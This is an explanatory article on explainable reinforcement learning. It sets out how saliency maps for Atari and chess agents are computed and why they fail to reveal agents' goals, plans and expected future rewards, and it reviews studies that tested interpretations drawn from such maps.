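# Explaining the long-term goals and future rewards of reinforcement-learning agents: what single-frame saliency maps leave out

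## Agents, rewards, value estimates and saliency maps

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, observes an environment, chooses actions and learns from experience which choices bring it reward. Many agents take images as input and choose actions with a neural network, whose millions of parameters do not show why a particular action was chosen. To explain a choice, researchers often draw a saliency map, a heat map over the input image that marks the regions with the most effect on one of the network's outputs. A single-frame map is computed for one moment and drawn on the image from that moment.

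The Atari game Ms. Pacman, in which the player steers a character through a maze of dots while ghosts chase it, is a common test case. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) print a frame of the game beside the saliency map of an agent that has just chosen to go right. The bright pixels roughly show which area mattered but, as the researchers note, they do not show why the agent goes right. It could be heading for a row of dots or a cherry, or escaping a ghost. The map also does not show which future points the agent's value estimate includes, or whether the agent expects them immediately or after a long detour.

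Viewers have to guess, and their guesses differ. Iyer and colleagues showed people another moment of the game and asked where Ms. Pacman would go next. Of those who saw plain screenshots, 75 per cent said left, to eat the cherry, while 60 per cent of those who saw maps of the objects that affected the agent's estimate said down, towards the dots.

### The loop and the return

A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a numerical reward and the next observation. The policy turns observations into actions, and the reward function determines the reward. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) describes this setup for Ms. Pacman. The agent picks one of nine joystick actions, the game repeats that action for four frames, and the basic reward is the rise in the score over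 those frames. A dot is worth 10 points, a power pill 50 and a cherry 100. A power pill also turns the ghosts blue and edible for a short time, and the ghosts eaten during that time are worth 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 points in turn.

The observation covers only the immediate past. It stacks the last four frames at which the agent made a choice, because a single frame does not show which way anything is moving.

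What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later rewards counted for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for every step of delay. Suppose Ms. Pacman is at a junction and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If she goes left, she eats three dots in a row, for a return of 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 10 = 27.1. If she goes right, she crosses two empty squares and then eats a power pill, for a return of 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 50 = 40.5. Right is the better choice, although it brings no reward for the first two steps. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, left is better, with a return of 17.5 against 12.5. The discount factor is therefore part of the reason for the move, but it isn't visible on the screen.

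Real agents usually look much further ahead than three steps. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) sets $\gamma$ at 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value.

### Value estimates, and how agents choose

No agent knows its return in advance, since the ghosts may move in unexpected ways and the policy itself may involve chance. So the agent learns to predict it. The prediction is a value estimate, and it comes in two forms:

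$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

$V$ is the expected return from a state $s$ if the agent follows its policy $\pi$ from there. $Q$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the ways play could continue. At the junction, ignoring everything after the third step, $Q$ is 27.1 for left and 40.5 for right.

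A deep Q-network (DQN) takes the stacked frames as input and outputs one Q-value for each possible action, and the agent takes the action with the largest Q-value. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) told lay participants in a Pacman study that the agent picks the action for which it predicts the highest score, and that one agent may give more weight to normal pills while another favours power pills.

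The network acquires its Q-values by Q-learning, which corrects each estimate a little after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the error. It compares the old estimate with the reward $r$ received plus the discounted value of the best action $a'$ in the next state $s'$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. (A DQN makes the correction by adjusting the network's parameters, so estimates for similar states shift together.) In the corridor on the right, the square beside the power pill comes to have a value of 50. The square before it has no reward of its own and settles at 0.9 × 50 = 45, and the junction settles at 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The updates pass back only the number, without any record that a power pill produced it. When the DQN plays, it computes the Q-values in one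 pass through the network without searching through possible futures, and the procedure doesn't require it to produce an explicit route.

An actor-critic agent has an actor, which gives a probability for each action, and a critic, which estimates $V$. The agent draws its move from the actor's probabilities. In the agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained, the actor and critic share one network up to its last layer. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge each action. In the simplest version, the algorithm computes $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$ after each step. A positive result means the step went better than the critic predicted, so the algorithm makes that action more probable. If the critic rates the junction at 36 and the next square to the right at 45, a step right gives 0 + 0.9 × 45 − 36 = 4.5, and the agent will go right more often.

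After training, the critic plays no part in choosing moves. Explaining the critic's estimate therefore explains the agent's prediction, which is not quite the same as explaining the actor's choice. Greydanus and colleagues drew a separate saliency map for each, and they report that the regions that most affect the actor generally differ a good deal from those that most affect the critic.

### Where saliency maps come from

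Saliency maps fall into several families based on how they measure a region's effect. Gradient methods compute how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel. Perturbation methods blur or cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the output changes. Grad-CAM computes gradients only back to the network's last pattern-detecting layer, so it marks broad regions instead of single pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output value backwards through the network, in proportion to what each unit contributed, until every pixel has a share. Attention maps show the weights that some networks are designed to assign to different parts of the image before they produce an action.

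Researchers developed most of these techniques for image classifiers, networks that label pictures. Greydanus and colleagues borrow the example of a classifier that detects robins. If covering the bird changes the label and covering the branch does not, the map shows that the label depended on the bird. This explains most of the decision, because the classifier gives each image one label and that label does not affect later events.

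Because many agents contain the same type of network as image classifiers, saliency techniques carry over with hardly any change, but agents make a different kind of decision. Huber gives the example of a warehouse robot crossing an empty stretch of floor. An observer cannot make sense of the movement without knowing about the empty shelf at the far end, which may be out of view. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) make the more general criticism that explanations taken over from classifiers highlight what in the current environment drives an action and omit what the agent expects the action to achieve.

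### Reward function, goal and plan

The question "What is the agent after?" can be about its reward function, its goal or its plan. The reward function is the signal used in training, such as the points in Ms. Pacman. A goal is the outcome that the agent's behaviour is organised to bring about, such as a maze empty of dots. A plan is a sequence of future actions or states, such as going along the top corridor, down to the power pill and then after the nearest ghost. The agent may represent this sequence somewhere in its network, or the sequence may merely result from following its policy as the game runs.

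How much can vary behind a single picture is clear from an experiment by Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. (XRL is short for explainable reinforcement learning.) They trained four DQN agents on Ms. Pacman with four different reward functions:

- one point for every dot;
- one point for every power pill and every blue ghost;
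- half a point for every time step survived;
- minus half a point for every time step alive, which rewards a quick death.

They then generated explanations of all four agents for the same twenty game situations. In each situation, the screen is identical for all four agents, but their goals are very different.

Towers and colleagues treat the reward function as the goal, which is convenient for a test that needs a known right answer, but it is safer to keep the two separate. Rewards specify an agent's goals only indirectly, as Huber stresses, and an agent can learn to pursue something else that happened to accompany reward in training. People also misjudge what the reward function contains. Greydanus and colleagues found that some partly trained Ms. Pacman agents were not tracking the ghosts at all. They then checked the rewards and saw that being caught brought a reward of zero, so the agents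 received no direct penalty for something human players assume is bad.

Goals also affect behaviour in ways that no single picture can show. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, draws on the psychologist Fritz Heider's point that an actor with a goal will try another way when one is blocked. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or knocks it down, whereas iron filings drawn towards a magnet stop at the obstacle. To apply that test to an agent, someone has to change the maze and watch what the agent does next.

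Explanations can also be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the agent's behaviour as a whole. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, adds a level in between. It sorts methods by whether they explain a policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action. Single-frame saliency maps fall in the last group. The question "Where is it going?" doesn't fit neatly into one level, because people ask it about a single action but the answer lies in the sequence that follows.

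### Why people ask what an action is for

Yau and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Bertram Malle that around 70 per cent of everyday explanations of behaviour appeal to intention. Malle's *Folk Theory of Mind* (2003) makes intentionality the central concept in the framework people use to understand one another. Knobe and Malle give the example of Jessie, who has punished her son. One explanation is that he broke a window, and another is that she is a tyrant. Both may be true, but only the first is meant to capture how Jessie herself reached the decision, while the second gives a cause she would never have cited to herself. Similarly, a bright patch over a ghost in a saliency map marks a cause of Ms. Pacman's move but doesn't show whether she is fleeing the ghost or hunting it.

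The 70 per cent figure describes people explaining people, so it is only indirect evidence of what they want from a game-playing program. Miller's review gives some reason to extend it to artificial agents, citing an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Malle that people assign these agents human-like traits and will therefore expect the kind of explanations they give for human behaviour. The review also discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that "why" can mean "how come?" or "what for?". Physics answers the first question for a round planet, but a ball bearing also has an answer to the second, because somebody wanted it to roll. Miller expects questions about goals to come up more often with a robot that plans a search-and-rescue mission than with a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders, because the robot chooses its steps to serve several goals.

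Miller's review also finds that people rarely want the whole cause of an event. They ask why one thing happened instead of another, such as why the agent went right when there were dots on the left. A DQN does have a value for each alternative, but at the junction these values are 40.5 and 27.1, and the difference of 13.4 points does not identify any event that the questioner could recognise.

People readily attribute purposes to things they see moving. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and asked them to describe what they saw. The viewers attributed intentions, emotions and personality traits to the shapes. Someone looking at a saliency map of Ms. Pacman may likewise give a confident account of the agent's goals with no basis in the map.

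## How a single-frame map is computed and what it leaves out

Greydanus and colleagues make their maps by blurring a small part of the screen, running the network again and measuring how much the outputs change.

Their agents are actor-critics with a memory that carries over between steps. At each step, the network combines this memory with one frame, which the researchers convert to greyscale, shrink and crop to 80 by 80 pixels. It outputs a value estimate and one raw score, called a logit, for each action. A softmax function then turns the logits into the actor's action probabilities.

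### Blur, rerun, compare

For a point $(i,j)$ in the current frame $I_t$, the method builds an altered frame:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \bigl(1 - M(i,j)\bigr) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

$A(I_t)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame. $M(i,j)$ is a mask of weights that are highest at the chosen point and fade towards 0 a few pixels away, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The altered frame is therefore the original, blurred around $(i,j)$. A grey square would be simpler, but the network may react to its edges and colour. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly gives the network less precise information about where the ball is.

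The network then runs again on the same history, with the smudged frame in place of the latest one. If $I_{1:t}$ stands for all the frames so far and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same sequence with only frame $t$ altered, the scores for the actor and the critic are

$$S_{\pi}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\|\pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t})\bigr\|^2, \qquad S_{V}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(V(I_{1:t}) - V(I'_{1:t})\bigr)^2$$

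Here $\pi_u$ is the list of logits. The first formula computes half the sum of the squared changes in the logits. The second does the same for the single value estimate, $V$. If smudging a region lowers $V$ from 3 to 1, the region scores ½ × 2² = 2. If smudging a region lowers $V$ from 3 to 2, it scores 0.5, so one with half the effect appears a quarter as bright.

Greydanus and colleagues compute a score at every fifth pixel across and down, which takes 16 × 16 = 256 reruns per frame. They enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the screen and lay it over the picture, in blue for the actor and red for the critic.

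### Maps for the chosen action

The blue map pools the changes in all the logits, so it shows which regions affect the policy as a whole, not which ones favour the action the agent took. If smudging a region raises every logit by 1, the region gets a positive score even though the softmax probabilities of the actions don't change.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows what this pooling does in a chess position. The chess program Stockfish, playing white, moves a bishop to b6, where it traps black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes white's prospects worse whatever white plays, so the value estimate drops and the queen appears salient. A black pawn on c6 also appears salient, because removing it makes another bishop move more attractive, which changes the policy without changing the value of the move to b6.

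Their alternative, SARFA (short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), needs only the agent's Q-values. It removes a feature, such as a chess piece or a patch of the screen, which turns state $s$ into $s'$, and makes two comparisons. One is the change in how strongly the Q-values favour the chosen action $\hat a$:

$$p(\hat a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = p(\hat a \mid s) - p(\hat a \mid s')$$

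The sum runs over every available action $b$. The other comparison is how far the removal rearranges the remaining actions among themselves. SARFA applies the same softmax to every action except $\hat a$, before and after the removal, and measures the difference between the two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is 0 when they are identical. It then combines the two results:

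$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

$S$ is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, so it is low whenever either is low. Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 1 and takes the first. The table compares SARFA with the simpler score of Iyer and colleagues, which is the fall in the chosen action's Q-value.

| Effect of the removal | Q-values afterwards | Iyer and colleagues' score | Δp | K | SARFA |
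|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers all three actions | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowers the chosen action only | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Raises one alternative | 2, 2.5, 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

SARFA drops a feature that matters equally to every action, like the white queen, while the simpler score treats it the same as a feature that supports the chosen action. The black pawn corresponds to the bottom row. $K$ is meant to lower the scores of such features, but in this small example it lowers them by only 0.01. The penalty grows when there are many alternatives and removing the feature reorders them thoroughly, as can happen in chess.

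In chess, SARFA does seem to pick out the right pieces. Puri and colleagues had three strong players mark the pieces that mattered in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched those marks better than maps from either of the older methods. They also gave fifteen puzzles to forty club-level players, who solved about 57 per cent without a map and 72 per cent with SARFA's maps. Players solved 41 per cent with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues and 25 per cent with maps made by the method of Iyer and colleagues, so a map that marks the wrong pieces can be worse than none. The study measured how well a map works as a hint, not how well it conveys the program's plan.

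SARFA thus comes closer to answering the question people tend to ask, which is why the agent chose this move and not another. But its inputs are Q-values, and each Q-value already reduces everything the agent expects to happen afterward to one number.

### What drops out

Other saliency methods measure influence differently, and their results can disagree badly. *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Sundar, 2018) applied four of them to the same DQN and the same frame of Ms. Pacman, and the maps suggested very different reasons for the move. Most of the gaps described below don't depend on the method, although those involving memory and sign depend partly on how the method is designed.

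The method blurs part of the latest frame only and leaves the network's memory of earlier, clear frames unchanged. If the network has followed the ball in Pong for ten frames, blurring the ball in the eleventh may make little difference to its output, so the ball stays dark on the map. Greydanus and colleagues report a similar map for their Pong agent, with little highlighted besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approaches. They attribute this to the game's predictability, since the ball and the opponent move by fixed rules and the agent needs to watch them little from frame to frame. A network that keeps the ball's course in memory would produce the same map.

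They tested memory separately, by shrinking the memory vector by 1 per cent and measuring the change in the policy. In Pong and Breakout the effect peaked just before the ball met the paddle, while in Space Invaders the pattern was less clear. They call these results preliminary, because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The numbers in the memory also have no positions on the screen, so they can't be drawn on a saliency map. The problem is smaller for a DQN without memory, because a method can blur all four of its stacked frames at once.

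**Direction.** Squaring removes the sign of the change in $V$. A region scores 2 whether smudging it lowers $V$ from 3 to 1, as it might for a cherry, or raises $V$ from 3 to 5, as it might for a ghost.

This loss is easy to repair. Iyer and colleagues mask one whole object at a time and keep the sign, so their score is $w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$, where $s_o$ is the state without the object. They call an object with a positive score "good" and one with a negative score "bad". Sundar subtracts in the opposite order, so the signs in the two sets of maps have opposite meanings. Iyer and colleagues take a positive score to mean that the object brings future reward, which is a little too strong. The shield in Space Invaders may earn no points, but if removing it exposes the ship to fire, the Q-value will fall and the shield will count as good.

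Even with the sign restored, a map may not show which route the agent will take. In one of Sundar's frames, Ms. Pacman goes left. The map shows that pellets up and to the left support the move, as does a row of pellets down and to the right. Sundar names two likely paths from there, either left and then up through the first group or down and then right through the second.

**Which rewards, and when.** The value estimate is a discounted sum. If $\bar r_k$ is the reward that the agent expects $k$ steps from now, and $\bar r'_k$ is the same expectation after the smudge, the critic's score is

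$$S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl(\sum_k \gamma^k\,(\bar r_k - \bar r'_k)\Bigr)^2$$

The method uses only the sum of the discounted rewards, so different reward sequences can produce the same score. Suppose two agents have a discount factor of 0.5. One expects nothing for three steps and then a reward of 24, which is worth 24 × 0.125 = 3 now. The other expects 1.6 at each of four steps starting immediately, which is worth 1.6 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125) = 3. If two-thirds of each agent's expected reward depends on one region, smudging that region lowers each estimate from 3 to 1. Both regions score 2, although one agent expects a single large reward later and the other expects a series of small ones starting now.

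Changes in predicted rewards can also cancel out. If smudging a doorway makes the network stop predicting an early reward worth 2 and start predicting a later one also worth 2 after discounting, $V$ doesn't change. The doorway therefore stays dark on the map, even though the agent now predicts different rewards. Gradient maps have the same weakness, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Avoiding it requires an agent that predicts the reward at each future step separately, so that each prediction can have its own map.

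A heat map can colour only the pixels of the current frame. If the agent is heading for another room or for something that has not yet appeared, the map cannot show that destination. At most, it can colour a visible sign of it, such as a door.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA, which tests one feature at a time, ignores how features depend on each other. This can matter a great deal for explaining goals. Suppose Ms. Pacman is heading for a power pill and there is an equally good one on the other side. Hiding her target would not change the best return, because she could get the other pill instead. With a perfectly accurate value estimate, the pill she is heading for would therefore score zero.

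### When one value fits two futures

The two-pill example is close to one that Yau and colleagues use to prove a more general result. They show that, in general, no method can use an agent's finished Q-values to recover the future the agent expects. Their proof uses a decision problem with two routes, each worth 2, in which the agent breaks the tie arbitrarily.

Two agents in such a problem can have identical tables of Q-values even if one always takes the upper route and the other always takes the lower. At the fork, both agents have a Q-value of 2 for up and 2 for down. In the states before the fork, the Q-values depend only on the larger of those two numbers, so they also match. A procedure that takes only the table as input must give the same answer for both agents, and if it names a single route, it is wrong about one of them.

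By the same reasoning, two critics that give the same output for every picture, smudged or clear, have identical red maps. The agents' policies differ at the fork, so their blue maps may differ there. But on the approach to the fork, both agents go forward, and their blue maps need not show which way each will turn later.

Ties like this are common in small, orderly environments. On an open grid, moving one step up and then one right leads to the same square as moving right first. Yau and colleagues found a tie in Taxi, a standard test problem in which a cab carries a passenger across a small grid.

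A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that the proof gives one counterexample and does not show that explanation after training is always impossible. The reviewer is right, but one counterexample is enough to rule out a method that is supposed to work for every agent. The proof does not show how often the problem arises in practice.

### Without ties, and with more than the values

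Remove the ties and a table of values can give away a good deal. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, rearranges the equation that links each Q-value to the value of the next state:

$$V(s') = \frac{Q(s,a) - r(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

If the reward and the discount factor are known and the environment involves no chance, the right-hand side gives the value of the state to which the action leads. If only one state has that value, it must be the next state. For example, at the Ms. Pacman junction from the previous section, going right has a Q-value of 40.5 and brings no immediate reward. The discount factor is 0.9, so the next square must have a value of 40.5 / 0.9 = 45. Repeating the calculation at the square with that value gives 50, which is the value of the square beside the power pill, so two divisions are enough to recover the route.

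The calculation also works when the estimates contain small errors. Adamczyk proves that if every two states differ in value by more than $\delta$, it can still identify the next state as long as the errors stay below $\delta / (2/\gamma + 2)$. The values 40.5, 45 and 50 are at least 4.5 apart, which allows errors of about 1 point. In a real maze with hundreds of squares, many values will be closer together, so the allowable error will be smaller.

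When two states have equal values, the method can only narrow the answer to a set. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a reward only at the exit. Every square $d$ steps from the exit has a value of $\gamma^d$, so the Q-values show whether an action brings the agent closer but not which of several equidistant squares it leads to.

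Training on several goals can separate such squares, since two squares that are equally far from one exit are usually not equally far from another. Letcher and colleagues use this in a procedure called P-learning, which starts with a guess about where each action leads and adjusts it until it agrees with the agent's Q-values for all its goals. In FourRooms, a small grid divided into four rooms, one goal was enough to recover where actions lead almost perfectly when moves always had the same result. Four goals were enough when wind could push the agent off course, and twenty when the agent could be teleported. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses the agent's policy instead of its Q-values. It proves that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of multi-step tasks must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that this model can be extracted from the policy.

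Given these results, "impossible" seems too broad a summary of what happens after training. But the methods behind them require far more information than a saliency map uses. P-learning requires the Q-values and policies for every goal, as well as the reward functions, while a single-frame map is computed from one moment and altered copies of it. A model of the environment also shows only where each action leads. At the fork with two routes worth 2, it gives both destinations correctly but doesn't show which one the agent will choose.

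Finding out where the agent will go requires its policy. With the policy and a simulator, the simplest method is to run the agent from the present state and see where it goes. The NeurIPS reviewer called this "a pretty easy thing to do" and asked what the proposed explanations add to it. If the agent always takes the upper route, the run will show it taking that route. If it chooses between the routes with equal probability, there is no single future to recover, but repeated runs will show how often it takes each one. An exact tie is unlikely in a trained DQN, because small errors might give one route an estimated value of 2.003 and the other 1.998, and the agent takes the route with the higher value.

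The theorem therefore rules out a universal decoder that works from Q-values alone, but it still allows running the agent forward or recording its expectations while it learns. Yau and colleagues propose the second approach with their belief maps.

Such a record is still useful because a simulation shows what will happen, while the agent's estimate may rest on something else. If the critic learned that a bridge leads to a reward and somebody has since removed the bridge, the estimate may still be 2 even though every simulated run ends at the riverbank. The conference's meta-reviewer for the paper by Yau and colleagues called this mismatch between the agent's model and the true environment a major assumption that they had not stated at the start, and asked for experiments to show that it occurs in realistic settings. Without this mismatch, a forward run shows most of what a viewer wants to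 know about where the agent is going.

### What maps do show about the future

A critic's map depends on predicted reward, so it can highlight things that matter only later. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) illustrated this in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a network that computes $V$ in one branch and each action's advantage, $Q - V$, in another. They drew a gradient map for each branch in Enduro, a car-racing game. On an open road, the value branch responded to the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage branch hardly responded to the picture. When a car was directly in front, the advantage branch responded to it because the choice of action now mattered.

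Together, the two maps separate what matters now from what may matter soon, which a single map does not. But the value branch also responded to the score display, which may help to predict reward but isn't something the car is driving towards. Brightness in the distance doesn't always mean the same thing either. Greydanus and colleagues trained a weaker Enduro agent that focused on the far mountains and ignored a rival car nearby. They suppose it was using the mountains to steer.

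Object maps can also reflect a change in the agent's task. In Frostbite, the player jumps between rows of ice to build an igloo. Sundar shows frames in which a piece of ice supports the next jump, then one in which the igloo is complete and the agent is moving towards it. In that later frame, the ice has very little influence. A viewer who knows the rules can reasonably infer that the agent has finished with the ice.

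Chess offers stronger evidence, because a map can be checked against the definite sequence of moves in a combination. In one position from Puri and colleagues, Stockfish gives up its queen by capturing on h7. Black's king has to take the queen, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h5 while a white bishop guards the escape square on g6. SARFA's map of the queen move highlights the queen, the bishop and the rook, even though the rook doesn't move until the following turn. The map doesn't show the order of the moves or that they end in mate, and Puri and colleagues supply both from their knowledge of chess. SARFA works by removing pieces, so it also cannot highlight an empty square, however important that square is to the attack. Stockfish searches through future moves before it plays, so the example is weak evidence about whether an agent that doesn't search plans a comparable sequence.

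Playing the maps as a video restores some of the order of events. Greydanus and colleagues made saliency videos of three 2,000-frame games for each of their strong agents. Without the maps, they could not tell whether the Space Invaders agent was spraying shots at dense groups of aliens or picking out individual targets. In the videos, a particular alien turns blue when it affects the actor, then red when it affects the critic's estimate, and then the agent shoots. In Breakout, one part of the wall stays bright while the agent digs a tunnel there.

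The sequence in Space Invaders is good evidence of aiming, but no single frame contains it, and it is easiest to recognise after the shot has been fired. If the video stopped while the alien was still blue, the map would fit either an agent lining up a shot or one watching for enemy fire. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), which tests the conclusions researchers draw from such maps, notes that an agent's actions can interact over long periods and finds it unclear whether the maps usefully explain its behaviour.

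## What observers conclude from saliency maps, and how those conclusions were tested

Describing the Space Invaders agent as "aiming" implies a plan in which it picks out an alien, moves into position and fires in order to hit it. The saliency videos show only an alien lighting up before the shot. Greydanus and colleagues connected the highlighting to a plan by writing that the critic highlights the target "in anticipation of an upcoming reward".

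Greydanus and colleagues also found a plan in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Once the ball has opened a tunnel through the wall, it can bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall and score quickly. Researchers already knew that strong agents dig such tunnels. Greydanus and colleagues expected promising spots in the wall to become bright early in the game and stay bright, but the critic's map was almost blank until the digging began. Twenty frames later, the far left end of the wall lit up and stayed bright for the next 70 frames. They describe the agent as entering and leaving a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

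For those 70 frames, blurring the left end of the wall changes the critic's estimate. This could be because the critic predicts that the ball will get through, or because it has only learned that a gap there tends to come before high scores. In the second case, the agent might not be steering the ball towards the gap.

In Pong, saliency maps changed the researchers' explanation of how their agent won. The agent beat the built-in opponent in over 95 per cent of games, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. After watching plain videos, the researchers thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But the maps highlighted little as the ball approached and only the ball after the shot, so the researchers concluded instead that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this one opponent. The second explanation may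 well be better, but they did not test it by changing how the opponent plays.

### Hint pixels and 31 students

Greydanus and colleagues ran one test with a known right answer. They marked the top of each frame with "hint pixels" whose brightness encoded an expert agent's most likely move. One group of agents learned to copy the expert using these hints. A control group learned the same way, but with random values in the hint pixels. When training stopped, both groups scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

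They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Without the maps, 11 students said the control agent had the more robust strategy, and 15 chose the agent that relied on the hints. With the maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 the other. Five could not tell either time. The maps also changed what the students thought the agent that relied on the hints was using. At first 67.7 per cent named the ball, but after seeing the maps the same percentage named the hint pixels.

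All the students watched the agents without the maps first and then with them, so some of the improvement may come from watching the agents twice. But students who changed their minds generally said they did so because the first agent was following "the green dots", which suggests that the maps caused most of the improvement.

The task suited the method well because observers had to find a patch of pixels in the current frame, which a saliency map can mark directly. The questions did not cover where the agent would send the ball or what it was trying to achieve, and neither agent had learned from reward.

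### Forty-six claims and three experiments

Few researchers check their readings of saliency maps even this far. For *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four types of saliency map, and in 11 of them found 46 claims about agents that used maps as evidence. In all 46, a bright region is taken to be something the agent is focusing on. In 40 (87 per cent), the map and the agent's behaviour are also used to infer what the agent must have learned. Only three of the claims are accompanied by any further experiment.

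Many of the claims are about goals or plans. One is that Ms. Pacman enters a tunnel at the side of the maze because it is the shortest way to a cherry that has just appeared at the other end. Another is that an agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance". The evidence is that the bright region has moved from the cars to the counter showing how many it still has to pass. The maps would look much the same if Ms. Pacman had entered the tunnel for some other reason.

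The three tested claims show that a check can be simple. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pacman agent was memorising positions, so they put an extra pellet right beside its usual route, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down. The agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that a submarine agent in Seaquest had not learned to come up for air. They ran the game several times and found that the agent usually died of suffocation.

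Each of these tests could have had the opposite result. Atrey and colleagues contrast them with a claim that a Seaquest agent shot at a diver because it had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy, and say it is unclear what observation could disprove that claim. They also suspect that the way people understand games interferes with how they interpret saliency maps. A human player sorts the screen into objects and works out what causes what, then assumes that a bright region corresponds to one of those objects and that several bright regions together indicate a strategy.

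### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim so that an experiment can contradict it. The claim should name the salient objects, what their salience implies the agent has learned to represent, and the behaviour this representation produces. In the tunnel example, the salience of the bricks implies that the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which leads it to move the paddle to send the ball there. If this is right, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should be salient too.

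Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the state of the game. They used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the position of every object. When they move the bricks, the game draws an ordinary screen. Blurring or masking pixels instead creates a picture that the game would not draw, and the network's response to it may not mean much. The change also has to preserve the idea under test. Mirroring the wall does this, because a tunnel in the wall moves but is still a tunnel. Moving the player can change several relevant things at once.

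They trained actor-critic agents on Breakout and on Amidar, in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. They computed three types of saliency map for each altered state, one using gradients, one using blurring and one using masking of whole objects.

The Breakout test began with a frame in which the saliency map highlighted the gap in the wall. When the wall was mirrored, the highlight did not follow the gap to the other side, even when the ball and paddle were mirrored too, which kept all three in the same positions relative to each other. Sliding the wall sideways a few pixels at a time made the gap less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right.

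A bright gap is therefore poor evidence that the agent recognises tunnels in general. The agent may instead have learned to send the ball at one particular stretch of wall. The experiment doesn't settle the question because it measured only brightness, not whether the agent aimed at the gap in its new position. The agent may also have rarely seen a mirrored wall in training.

In saliency maps of Amidar, the score display was often as bright as the player's character. One explanation was that the agent used the score to track its position along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random values, freezing it for the whole game, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. All four changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, usually because it died early. But the saliency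 of the score display changed over time almost as it did in a normal game. For the object saliency maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27.

The maps correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, since changing it made the agent play worse. But they gave almost no indication of how it mattered, because the score was equally bright on the maps when the agent played well and when it died early.

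The last experiment tested an impression from the videos that enemies in Amidar grow brighter as they approach the player, which would fit an agent that watches for nearby threats. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency for five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer or farther away themselves. They report no substantial relationship, although in the blur-based maps all five enemies showed a weak correlation in the expected direction during ordinary play, between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13, with no consistent direction, so distance probably did not cause the weak pattern in ordinary play.

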